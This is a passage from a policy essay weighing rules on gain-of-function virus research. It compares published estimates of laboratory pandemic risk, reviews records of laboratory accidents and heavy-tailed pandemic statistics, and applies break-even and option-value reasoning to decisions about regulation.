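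A proven leak could do the same for laboratory safety. This is the most charitable reading of Ebright's argument that Congress would act only after people took a laboratory origin seriously, and American policy gives it some support. When President Trump restricted funding for gain-of-function research in May 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* said he had "long theorized" that COVID-19 came from the Wuhan institute. The theory was unproven, but his belief in it was apparently enough for him to act.

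Supporters who tie a rule to one story take a risk, however. If researchers found the virus's direct ancestor in a farmed raccoon dog, someone at even odds in Alexander's example should lower their estimate from 23.7 to 19.8 percent. Public support for laboratory rules might fall much further, because many people would conclude that the reason for the rules had disappeared. The administration did have another example, since the White House also blamed research for the 1977 Russian flu, according to The Washington Times (2025).

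### Making the case without the origin

Like Romney and Engber, several other writers have tried to leave the origin out of the argument. They include two epidemiologists in TIME's *Knowing the Origins of COVID-19 Won't Change Much* (2022) and Gostin and Gronvall in *The Origins of Covid-19* (2023). In *Forget about COVID-19's origins* (2026), Vora called the partisan fight over the question a waste of time and money.

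Alexander's calculation gives advocates of the rules a better argument than impatience, but it also supports part of the low-bar objection. Even odds on the origin do prove little, since they add about 2 points to the estimated danger in his example. Advocates can reply that the case for rules doesn't depend on those odds, because most of the estimated danger was there beforehand and would remain if the virus turned out to be natural. This reply is weaker for people who thought leaks nearly impossible. In the strong skeptic's case, almost all of the 10.4 percent estimate at even odds comes from the possibility that a leak has already happened.

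The advocate also has to show that the danger was already large, and Alexander's numbers can't establish that because he invented them. Suppose both of his probabilities were ten times smaller, so that the chance of a laboratory pandemic per decade was either 3.3 percent or 1 percent. The estimate would then start at 2.15 percent, rise to about 2.8 percent after a proven leak and hardly change after a disproof. Learning the origin would still make little difference, but the danger would be only a tenth as large, and a rule that was easily justified before might no longer be. Records of laboratory accidents can help establish which set of numbers is closer to the truth.

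## How likely a laboratory pandemic is and how many it could kill

The only two prominent candidates for a laboratory pandemic, the influenza of 1977 and COVID-19, are both disputed, so analysts can't measure the risk by counting past cases. They instead estimate the chances that a laboratory worker catches the virus, that the infection escapes to other people, and that the outbreak spreads around the world. Multiplying these chances gives the chance of a pandemic, usually per laboratory-year, meaning one laboratory working for one year. Multiplying that by the number of people a pandemic would kill gives the expected deaths.

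For example, if a laboratory has an infection once in 1,000 years, one infection in ten escapes, and one escape in ten becomes a pandemic that kills 10 million people, then each laboratory-year carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic and an expected toll of 100 deaths. This is an average over 99,999 laboratory-years with no pandemic and one in which 10 million people die. Errors multiply too, so if all three chances are ten times too high, the expected toll is a thousand times too high.

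The most detailed estimates concern bird flu. The H5N1 strain has killed nearly 60 percent of people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passes from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, announced that his laboratory had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The American funding pause of 2014 covered experiments of this kind, and scientists began to argue about the risk estimates.

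### Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate

The most often quoted figures come from *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014). Lipsitch and Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, both supported the pause. They applied their calculation only to work on virulent, transmissible influenza.

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the rate of infections from American records of accidents with select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government regulates most tightly. Between 2004 and 2010, four infections occurred in laboratories at biosafety level 3 (BSL3), the second-highest of four safety levels. The records cover 2,044 laboratory-years, which gives a rate of 0.2 percent per laboratory-year. They considered this a minimum because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other levels, whose infections they left out. A federal research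 institute recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of BSL3 work, or about 1 percent per full-time worker per year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby treated escape and worldwide spread as a single step. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) had simulated what happens after a laboratory worker catches such a virus. Lipsitch and Inglesby used this work to put the chance that the virus would spread widely at 10 to 20 percent, while simpler models gave anything from 5 to 60 percent.

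Multiplying 0.2 percent by 5 to 60 percent gives a pandemic risk of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory-year, or 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Axios' *The two-sided risks of lab-enhanced viruses* gave the range as 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, which is ten times too low.

To estimate deaths, Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 percent of the world's 7 billion people, as past influenza pandemics had, and kill between 1 and 60 percent of those infected. These inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. Their article originally gave 2 million to 1.4 billion, which they later corrected. Their original estimate of the expected toll, 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, is close to the range of about 1,700 to 1.6 million that the inputs give.

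The highest figure is nearly a thousand times the lowest, mostly because nobody knows how deadly an altered strain would be in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that this range might be too high, partly because most such work happens in laboratories safer than ordinary BSL3 and a virus that spreads among ferrets might not spread among people. The range might also be too low, since some countries have laxer standards than the United States.

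### Fouchier's estimate

Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* in January 2015 that these historical averages ignored the precautions in laboratories like his. He used the same American records but pointed out that none of the infections in them involved a virus, so he put the rate for virologists at less than one infection per 70,000 workers per year.

He then reduced this rate to allow for the precautions in Rotterdam. He assumed that airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs made an infection at least ten times less likely. He estimated that vaccination would prevent 65 percent of the remaining infections, and that giving antiviral drugs after any exposure would prevent 80 percent of those left. For a laboratory with ten workers, the result is less than one infection in a million years.

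Fouchier also lowered the estimated chance of spread, starting from the same 5 to 60 percent. He divided it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus, by another 100 because a quarantined worker would expose at most one person instead of the usual hundred or so, and by 2 because the viruses had adapted to ferrets. He concluded that a worker would infect someone else far less often than once in 33 billion years. He called this risk "negligible," since the Earth is about 5 billion years old.

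### The reply

Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, rejected nearly every step of Fouchier's argument. They argued first that a record of no infections does not show that the rate is below one divided by the number of laboratory-years. A statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the rate at 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence, when an event has not happened in *n* trials. For 2,044 laboratory-years the upper limit is 0.15 percent, only a little below the 0.2 percent that Fouchier was disputing. The proper limit is higher, because many of those laboratory-years were spent on bacteria.

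They called Fouchier's factor of ten for safer facilities and his factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary. They estimated that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times, and only if someone noticed the infection quickly. The 0.2 percent rate also came partly from workers who already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so reducing it for these protections would count them twice.

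Their most practical objection was that a virus can leave a well-run laboratory by mistake. In three incidents involving the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff moved dangerous material out of BSL3 facilities because they wrongly believed it was safe. Vaccinating and monitoring staff at the laboratory the material left does little to protect people at the laboratory that receives it.

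They also noted that Fouchier had once called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make." If results in ferrets are weak evidence about people, the experiments are less dangerous than critics feared but also less useful for predicting pandemics.

Their criticism of the assumed factors is convincing, but it does not show that the precautions make little difference. Airtight cabinets and vaccination must reduce the risk, but nobody in this exchange had measured by how much. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that risk estimates should be lower for safer laboratories and left the size of the reduction to impartial assessors.

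Finally, Lipsitch and Inglesby cited an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord and colleagues that when a calculation yields a tiny risk, the chance that the calculation is wrong may be much larger than the risk itself. If someone is 99.9 percent sure that Fouchier's model is right, and otherwise accepts the lowest figure in the 2014 estimate, 1 in 10,000, the combined risk is about 1 in 10 million per year. That is more than 3,000 times Fouchier's figure, and almost all of it comes from the 0.1 percent chance that the model is wrong.

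Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, thought the research too dangerous even at Fouchier's infection rate. In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, Klotz (2015) considered 30 laboratories working for ten years, for which Fouchier's rate gives a 0.03 percent chance of at least one infection. Klotz assumed that one infection in ten would cause a pandemic and that a pandemic would kill 140 million people, which gives 4,200 expected deaths, or 14 per laboratory-year.

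However, Klotz accepted only half of Fouchier's calculation. If Fouchier's estimate of the chance of spread is also used, the same sum comes to at most about one death over the whole decade. In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"*, Fouchier (2015) answered that he did not consider such arguments valid grounds for restricting a particular line of research.

### The Gryphon assessment

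During the pause, the US government paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, for a fuller assessment. Rocco Casagrande, who led the work, presented the results in January 2016. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) mainly compared altered viruses with natural ones. The team estimated that work with the SARS virus at BSL3 was only 3 percent as likely to cause an infection as work with seasonal influenza at BSL2. It also found that few accidents with even the most contagious influenza viruses would start a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics.

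A month later Casagrande told the National Academy of Sciences that missing data had "prevented a rigorous assessment of absolute risk." Most laboratory accidents start with human error, but apart from figures on animal bites, the team found very little data on how often people in biology laboratories make mistakes, so it had to borrow error rates from other industries. This problem affects comparisons between viruses less, because the same unknown error rate applies to both and largely cancels out.

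*A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) quotes some absolute estimates from the team's draft. About 2 percent of laboratory infections with seasonal influenza would cause a local outbreak, and about 20 percent of those outbreaks would become pandemics, so 0.4 percent of infections would lead to a pandemic. The team knew of no infections in about 100 laboratories over 20 years. If three had gone unnoticed, these laboratories together would cause a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

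Klotz used the draft's figures to estimate that laboratory work on bird flu that spreads among mammals would cause one pandemic in about 5.6 million laboratory-years, or 16 expected deaths per laboratory-year if a pandemic killed 90 million people. He suspected that the true risk was 50 times higher, because he thought one infected worker could start a pandemic directly, which would make the draft's separate step for a local outbreak unnecessary. This objection goes too far because laboratories monitor their workers' health and can isolate them, so it makes sense to estimate how many infections get past these controls. How often staff would notice an infection in time was also a large part of the dispute with Fouchier.

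Casagrande also pointed out that a large relative increase in risk may start from a very low level, and that another scientist down the hall may be working with a more dangerous natural virus. He thought much of the disagreement came from different opinions about how much baseline risk is acceptable, which more data on accidents cannot settle.

### Where the gap comes from

| Estimate | Infections per laboratory-year | Chance that an infection spreads | Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | Expected deaths per laboratory-year |
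|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 0.2% | 5–60% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,700 to 1.6 million |
| Klotz, from Gryphon's draft | 0.0045% | 0.4% | 1 in 5.6 million | 16 |
| Klotz, with Fouchier's infection rate | 0.0001% | 10% | 1 in 10 million | 14 |
| Fouchier | under 0.0001% | 0.00025–0.003% | under 1 in 33 billion | not given |

Fouchier's estimate of the chance of a pandemic is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The estimates differ by a factor of 2,000 on infections and 20,000 on spread. Fouchier assumed three round numbers, 10, 100 and 100, which together account for a factor of 100,000. The remaining factor of 400 comes from his choice of data, the estimated effects of vaccines and drugs, and the factor of 2 for ferrets.

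Fouchier reported that ferret transmission studies had gone on for a decade without a recorded infection. This doesn't settle the dispute, because a decade without infections is more likely than not under either estimate. By Klotz's formula, 30 laboratories working for ten years would have a 55 percent chance of no infections even at the higher rate of 0.2 percent.

Alexander's invented figures were a 10 or 33 percent chance of a laboratory pandemic per decade. By comparison, Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate comes to between 3 and 26 percent per decade if there are 30 laboratories, as Klotz guessed. The upper end is close to the chance of a natural influenza pandemic, since these have occurred about every 30 years, as Fouchier noted. Klotz's calculation from the Gryphon draft gives about 1 in 20,000 per decade, and Fouchier's figures give less than 1 in 100 million.

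The estimates can support only rough, order-of-magnitude judgments at best, so they cannot justify a rule that is worth having at a risk of 1 in 1,000 but not at 1 in 3,000. They can still show that an experiment on a virus that could kill 100 million people needs to be far safer than ordinary laboratory work, because even a 1 in 10 million chance of that many deaths amounts to ten expected deaths. Whether ten expected deaths are too many also depends on the value of the experiment, so the break-even calculation has to include that value.

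### The accident record

Laboratory accidents are common, but few infect anyone. American laboratories reported 639 releases of select agents between 2004 and 2010, according to Merler and colleagues. Eleven involved infections, none of which was fatal or spread to another person. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for "Human error in high-biocontainment labs"* (2019) counts 749 reported incidents between 2009 and 2015 and identifies human error as the main cause.

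*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a worldwide count of 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal, and attributes 69.3 percent of the incidents to workers' procedural errors. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases, six of which involved the bacteria *Salmonella* or *E. coli*. Most of the people infected had years of experience with pathogens, so training alone does not prevent accidents.

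All these counts are probably too low. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* notes that no existing list is complete, partly because the lists depend on people reporting their own accidents. Influenza is especially easy to miss, because a laboratory worker who catches a mild case will probably assume it came from a family member or a fellow passenger.

The laboratory infections most relevant to a pandemic are those with the SARS virus, a coronavirus that killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* lists six after the main epidemic: one in Singapore, one in Taiwan and four at a single laboratory in China. The student infected in Singapore in 2003 was working on a different virus and did not know that the samples also contained the SARS virus. The Taiwan infection happened later that year in a laboratory at the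 highest safety level.

In Beijing in 2004, a researcher infected with SARS in a laboratory passed the virus to her mother, who died, and to a nurse, who infected five more people. Health officials stopped the outbreak by tracing and quarantining contacts. This success is weak evidence that they could stop an escaped influenza virus, because SARS is easier to contain. People with SARS usually become infectious only after they feel ill. The outbreak does show that an infection can pass through several people before anyone recognizes a laboratory accident.

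In 1977, an H1N1 influenza strain reappeared after about 20 years and spread around the world. It was almost genetically identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza viruses mutate constantly, so most scientists think this one had been stored in a freezer. *Genomic population structure associated with repeated escape of Salmonella enterica ATCC14028s* includes it in a list of laboratory escapes. Fouchier replied that nobody knows what happened, and that scientists at the time worked with little containment and tested live strains on people. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall argued in 2015 that a vaccine trial or similar test was a more likely source than a laboratory accident.

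If either explanation is right, research-related activity caused a pandemic in the decades before COVID-19. However, the strain was an old natural one, and precautions were much weaker at the time. The episode therefore provides little evidence about the chance of an escape from a modern BSL3 laboratory, and none about how deadly an altered virus would be.

### Heavy tails

A record with few deaths can also be misleading when the distribution of harm has a heavy tail. Suppose that, of 1,000 escapes, 990 kill ten people each, nine kill 10,000 each, and one kills 50 million. A typical escape kills ten people, but the average is about 50,100, and the largest escape accounts for 99.8 percent of the deaths. A random sample of 100 of these escapes has a nine-in-ten chance of missing the largest. If it does, the sample average will probably be a few hundred deaths at most, more than a hundred times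 too low.

The same effect appears in Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for how deadly a strain might be. If a strain has a 90 percent chance of killing 1 percent of the people it infects and a 10 percent chance of killing 60 percent, the average fatality rate is 6.9 percent. The less likely, deadlier outcome accounts for 87 percent of the expected deaths.

Historical epidemics appear to have a heavy tail. In a 2021 study of epidemics since 1600, Marco Marani and colleagues measured each one's intensity, meaning its deaths divided by the world's population and by its duration. At the upper end of the scale, an epidemic ten times as intense was only about five times as rare. They also estimated that the yearly chance of an extreme epidemic could as much as triple in the coming decades, because new diseases are emerging from animals more often.

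In a 2020 paper, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb studied the death tolls of 72 epidemics and pandemics from the past 2,500 years, each of which had killed at least 1,000 people. The tail of the distribution was so heavy that the average would be infinite if the number of possible deaths had no limit. The true average is finite because a pandemic cannot kill more people than exist, but it depends mostly on the few largest events. The average of past tolls is a poor guide because one new event can outweigh all the earlier ones.

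Ancient death tolls are often little better than guesses, and small epidemics in antiquity left no record. Cirillo and Taleb got similar results when they varied the figures and dropped some events, which addresses the problem of inaccurate tolls better than that of missing epidemics. The data in both studies also come almost entirely from natural outbreaks, many of them before vaccines and modern hospitals. They are evidence of how bad a pandemic can become once it starts, but they can't be used to estimate how often laboratories will start one.

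### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman drew a more drastic conclusion about heavy tails in a 2009 paper on climate change. Cost-benefit analysis multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" concerns cases in which the probability of ever larger losses falls too slowly for this sum to be finite. For instance, the chance of losing 10 million lives might be 1 in 100, the chance of losing 100 million 1 in 1,000, the chance of losing 1 billion 1 in 10,000, and so on. Each step adds 100,000 expected deaths, so the total grows forever if there is no limit on the number of lives. Weitzman argued that this can easily happen when people have to judge the worst outcomes from limited data.

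William Nordhaus, another economist who studied climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, when the tail is heavy enough and people's aversion to loss grows without limit as they approach total ruin. People with such preferences would give up almost everything they own to remove a minute chance of catastrophe, and nobody does this. Weitzman agreed that society should not spend everything on one danger. He thought the theorem showed that the result of an analysis depends heavily on the limit the analyst sets on the worst possible loss.

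The world's population limits how many people a pandemic can kill. If the last step in the example is the death of all 8 billion people, with a chance of 1 in 80,000, the total stops at 400,000 expected deaths. The limit is much higher if we also count the future generations that human extinction would prevent, and much of the calculation then depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

Even if the possible losses had no limit, the theorem alone would not justify a ban on risky virus research, because there is also a small chance that the banned research would have prevented an enormous natural pandemic. If the possible losses are unlimited both with and without the ban, the expected loss is infinite in both cases, and comparing expected losses gives no reason to choose either.

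## What a rule costs and where the threshold falls

A rule against dangerous virus research may do the most harm by preventing discoveries that would have saved lives in a natural pandemic. Lipsitch pointed out that the money can go to other studies, so society loses only the difference between what the canceled study would have achieved and what its replacement achieves. Scientists have argued about the size of that difference since the ferret experiments of 2011.

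### What the research has achieved

Goodrum and colleagues list 23 viral diseases for which virology has produced vaccines or drugs. They add that COVID-19 would have killed many more people without the scientific response, which drew on earlier work with coronaviruses. But most virology does not make any virus more dangerous to people. Bahry went through their separate list of useful gain-of-function experiments and found that none of those that created or enhanced a potential pandemic virus had led to a product approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The list includes Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, but that vaccine uses an engineered virus that cannot reproduce. Bahry thinks the main benefit of the risky experiments is basic knowledge, which can prove useful in ways nobody foresees. For example, the PCR test came to rely on an enzyme from *Thermus aquaticus*, a bacterium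 that biologists discovered without any such test in mind.

The best example of gain-of-function research helping surveillance comes from Cambodia, where H5N1 bird flu infected 26 people in 2013 and killed 14. American investigators found that many patients carried strains with some of the mutations that had helped the virus spread between ferrets in the laboratory, and the World Health Organization coordinated work on a vaccine. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* that the quick response may have sped up a vaccine by at least a month, but they still considered the benefits unproven. The virus turned out not to be spreading between people, and a matched vaccine takes at least three to six months to roll out, which is too long to affect the peak of an epidemic.

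The warning signs are also unreliable, because a mutation can have different effects in different strains. Adam and colleagues describe a test in which the ferret mutations did not make a more recent strain of H5N1 transmissible. Defenders can reply that the mutations are still worth watching for. Warmbrod and colleagues point out that all the mutations in the original experiments were already circulating in nature, though not together in one strain.

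Even a reliable warning may come too late. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, counted about 1,400 bird H5N1 sequences in the main American database from a period with more than 1,580 outbreaks of dangerous bird flu. Most of the sequences were over eight months old when they became public. Meanwhile, most of China's live bird markets stayed open even though another strain, H7N9, had infected people and spread through the air between ferrets without any engineering, so a matching mutation in a database would hardly have prompted a faster response.

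The case that gain-of-function research helps produce vaccines and treatments is stronger. Casagrande's team, which assessed the research's benefits as well as its risks for the US government, found that manufacturers could not make enough flu vaccine without altering viruses to grow better. Regulators won't approve a new antiviral drug until its developers know how a virus might become resistant to it, and the team found no substitute for experiments that produce resistant viruses. Coronavirus researchers also need altered viruses that make laboratory animals ill in the way people get ill. In 2017, a team that included Ralph Baric, a coronavirus specialist at the University of North Carolina, reported that an experimental drug, remdesivir, reduced disease in mice infected with a mouse-adapted SARS virus. Remdesivir later became the first drug the FDA approved for COVID-19.

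The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, used the assessment to decide which experiments needed more oversight. A working group's draft of NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) lists vaccine growth and coronavirus animal models as the clearest benefits unique to such research, and finds few from work on pandemic flu. The working group did not think adapting human viruses to animals, or making weakened vaccine strains grow faster, carried significant risks. Much of the proven benefit therefore comes from experiments that a carefully drafted rule would not restrict. But making a virus more virulent or able to evade vaccines can help developers in ways nothing else can, and the group counted both among the riskiest changes to seasonal flu.

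### Safer alternatives

Lipsitch and Galvani argue that safer methods would do more for public health. They start from the Nuremberg Code, which followed the Nazi trials and requires that experiments on people yield results "unprocurable by other methods." Researchers can model viral proteins on a computer, test single proteins or viruses that cannot reproduce, and compare the genes of human and bird strains. They can also experiment with seasonal flu, to which people already have some immunity. These methods usually cost less, so a laboratory can test more variants. Lipsitch and Galvani concede that fully understanding how flu spreads among people will eventually require whole viruses.

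Whether a safer method can answer a research question depends on how the question is worded. From 2017, a US framework required researchers to show that no equally effective, less risky approach could answer their question. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Lipsitch said that some experiments would always pass this test. Only a dangerous experiment can show with certainty whether a particular strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets, but he thought the answer was not very useful because every strain is different. In *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, the philosopher Evans (2018) similarly argued that different experiments can serve the same values. If the aim is to save lives in a flu pandemic, research on a universal vaccine might be an alternative to a ferret experiment.

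Nobody has put a figure on the benefits. The NSABB draft noted that the assessment did not estimate how likely each benefit was, so the benefits could not be compared directly with the risks. Three scientists and philosophers quoted in The New Atlantis argued in 2014 that knowledge should count even though it is almost impossible to quantify, and that its value might justify taking more risk. Safer research also leads to unexpected discoveries, which weakens this argument. An advocate of the risky work would have to show that it leads to more of them.

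### What earlier restrictions delayed

Pauses in gain-of-function research have lasted longer than planned. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to stop certain H5N1 experiments for 60 days, but they didn't resume them for about a year (Epstein, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, 2025). When the government paused funding in October 2014, the Department of Health and Human Services had identified 18 projects that might be affected and expected the review to take 12 months (HHS, *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause*, 2014). The process ended in December 2017, more than three years later (NIH, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*).

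A broad rule can stop useful work, as happened in Baric's laboratory. MERS, a coronavirus that had killed over a third of the people known to have caught it, does not make mice ill, so Baric was altering it to test vaccines and drugs in them. The pause covered changes that might make the virus more dangerous to any mammal, so the National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked him to stop. Baric told a reporter, in a story that the public radio station WFDD carried, that adapting the virus to mice made it less able to infect human cells.

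The delay was probably short. Some MERS researchers got permission to restart in December 2014, two months after the pause began (KFF, *Scientists To Resume MERS Research Previously Halted By NIH*). Better animal models were still a research priority in 2016 (Uyeki, Erlandson and colleagues, *Development of Medical Countermeasures to Middle East Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus*), but mouse models resembling the human disease were available by 2017 (Goldstein and Weiss, *Origins and pathogenesis of Middle East respiratory syndrome-associated coronavirus*). MERS did not become a pandemic in those years, so the delay may have caused few deaths or none. A two-month delay to a vaccine in 2020 would have been much more serious.

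Other projects waited longer. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, said the pause had affected 21 projects. Ten received exceptions, and he called the other 11 "probably obsolete" (Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*). The virologist Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the original ferret studies, had warned NPR (2014) that continued pauses would slow improvements in vaccines and antivirals. During the pause, his team kept studying flu mutations with a safer method that used no live virus, but the restriction delayed its planned tests of those mutations in whole viruses.

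These records omit experiments that researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that many scientists worry the 2026 funding ban will deter proposals in this way. The administration says work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostics may continue, but vague wording could still discourage laboratories from attempting it.

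### The break-even probability

A simple formula shows how sure a government needs to be before a rule is worth its cost. Let *h* be the probability that the research is dangerous, and *r* the chance per year that it causes a pandemic if it is. The rule removes a share *e* of that risk, a pandemic causes a loss *L*, and the rule costs *C* per year. The rule pays, on average, if

*h* × *r* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

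Dividing both sides by *r* × *e* × *L* gives the break-even probability:

*h*\* = *C* / (*r* × *e* × *L*).

Suppose dangerous research has a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a pandemic, the rule halves that chance, and a pandemic costs $10 trillion. The rule then prevents an expected loss of $5 billion per year if the research is dangerous. If the rule costs $1 billion per year, it breaks even when the probability that the research is dangerous is 20 percent. In the table, the annual risk and the rule's cost vary, but the rule still halves the risk and a pandemic still costs $10 trillion.

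| Yearly risk if the research is dangerous | Yearly cost of the rule | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 billion | 20% |
| 0.1% | $2.5 billion | 50% |
| 0.1% | $5 billion | 100% |
| 1% | $1 billion | 2% |
| 0.01% | $1 billion | none |

At a cost of $5 billion, the rule breaks even only if the research is certain to be dangerous. In the last row of the table, it loses money even if the danger is certain. When the threshold is 2 percent, the rule is worth its cost even for someone who can only place the probability of danger somewhere between 10 and 90 percent.

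The probability *h* is not the probability that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Alexander's calculation showed that even odds on the origin may hardly change a person's estimate of the danger.

The $10 trillion figure is low for a pandemic as bad as COVID-19. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, including the value of lost lives and health. A higher loss lowers the threshold, but an analyst who puts a high value on lives lost in a laboratory pandemic must put the same value on the lives that canceled research would have saved.

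Those lives can make up most of the rule's cost. Suppose a natural pandemic has a 2 percent chance of happening each year and would also cost $10 trillion. If the canceled research would have reduced that loss by 1 percent more than its replacement does, canceling it costs an extra $2 billion per year on average. The total cost in the first row then rises from $1 billion to $3 billion, and the break-even probability from 20 to 60 percent. If the research would have reduced the loss by only 0.1 percent more, the break-even probability is 24 percent. The dispute over the research's benefits can therefore matter more than the dispute over what happened in Wuhan.

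The formula treats research as either dangerous or harmless, but someone who takes several risk estimates seriously can replace *h* × *r* with their weighted average. The $1 billion rule breaks even at an average risk of 1 in 5,000 per year. For 30 laboratories, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate is 15 times that, and Klotz's calculation from the Gryphon draft is almost 40 times lower. Someone who thinks Klotz's figure is probably right but gives Lipsitch and Inglesby's a 7 percent chance still has reason to support the rule.

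### Comparing the two mistakes

The right threshold is one half only when the two possible mistakes are equally costly. In the first row of the table, imposing the rule on harmless research wastes $1 billion per year. Failing to impose it on dangerous research loses $4 billion, which is the $5 billion of expected harm minus the $1 billion saved. The second mistake is four times as costly, so the threshold is one in five. If the rule cost $2.5 billion, each mistake would cost $2.5 billion and the threshold would be one half.

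The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the strength of evidence a scientist requires before accepting a hypothesis should depend on how serious a mistake would be. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so the scientist must judge whether it is strong enough. We want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

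Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the claim that the probability is correct.

Heather Douglas, another philosopher, extended the argument in 2000 to choices that scientists make before they reach any conclusion. In one of her examples, pathologists studying the chemical dioxin looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer makes needless regulation more likely, and leaving them out makes it more likely that a harmful chemical stays in use. Fouchier had no measurement of how well quarantine works, so he faced a similar choice when he assumed a factor of 100. At a workshop in 2015 he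 told Lipsitch, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense," according to The New Atlantis. But a government without numbers still has to allow the experiments or stop them, and either decision implies some view of the risk.

Inductive risk counts against the low-bar objection's demand for positive evidence of serious harm before any law. The evidence a government needs should depend on the rule, and a rule that imposes little burden needs less. The same reasoning supports the objection when a rule would do great damage if it turned out to be unnecessary. It does not justify raising the estimated probability of danger because a pandemic would be terrible. The formula already includes the size of the loss, so doing this would count it twice.

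### Waiting for better evidence

A government can also postpone a decision until it knows more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that waiting can be worth some loss when one of the choices is irreversible, such as building on wild land. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value."

Suppose an experiment would bring benefits worth $1 billion, but publishing its method has a 10 percent chance of doing $5 billion of harm. Going ahead has an expected gain of $500 million. Now suppose a two-year pause would cost $100 million and reveal whether the method is dangerous. Scientists would then go ahead only if it was safe, which is 90 percent likely, so the expected gain after paying for the pause would be $800 million. Because publication can't be undone, the pause is worthwhile even though the experiment passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

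Option value can also favor delaying a law. Suppose a ban would cost $1 billion because research teams would break up for good, and would prevent $5 billion of harm if the research is dangerous. At a 40 percent chance of danger, banning it now has an expected gain of $1 billion. Suppose the government could instead learn the truth by waiting two years, which would add $200 million in expected harm. It would then impose the ban only if the research was dangerous, and the expected gain would be $1.4 billion. But if the teams could easily re-form, the government might do better to impose the ban at once and lift it if the research proved safe.

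Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich, also economists, showed in 2000 that the prospect of learning more about a danger does not always justify greater caution in the meantime. It gives people a reason to limit their exposure until they know more, but it can also give them a reason to take fewer precautions now, since they will be able to choose better ones later. Which effect is stronger depends on their attitudes to risk.

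All of this assumes that someone will learn something useful. The 2014 pause led to a long risk assessment, but the assessors lacked basic data on human error in laboratories. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017), two of them, Ritterson and Casagrande, later called for research to fill such gaps, and the NSABB draft recommended that the government consider a system for collecting data on accidents. Waiting for these data makes more sense than waiting for proof of where COVID-19 came from, which may never arrive.

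### Where the low-bar objection survives

Even odds are sometimes not enough to justify a law, but the reason is usually another term in the formula. For example, the rule may not work. With the illustrative risk of 0.1 percent per year and a cost of $1 billion, a rule that removes less than 10 percent of the risk is not worth its cost, even if the research is certainly dangerous. A ban on federal grants could even increase the risk if the work moved elsewhere. If two-thirds of the risky experiments stopped and the rest moved to laboratories four times as prone to accidents, the total risk would rise by a third.

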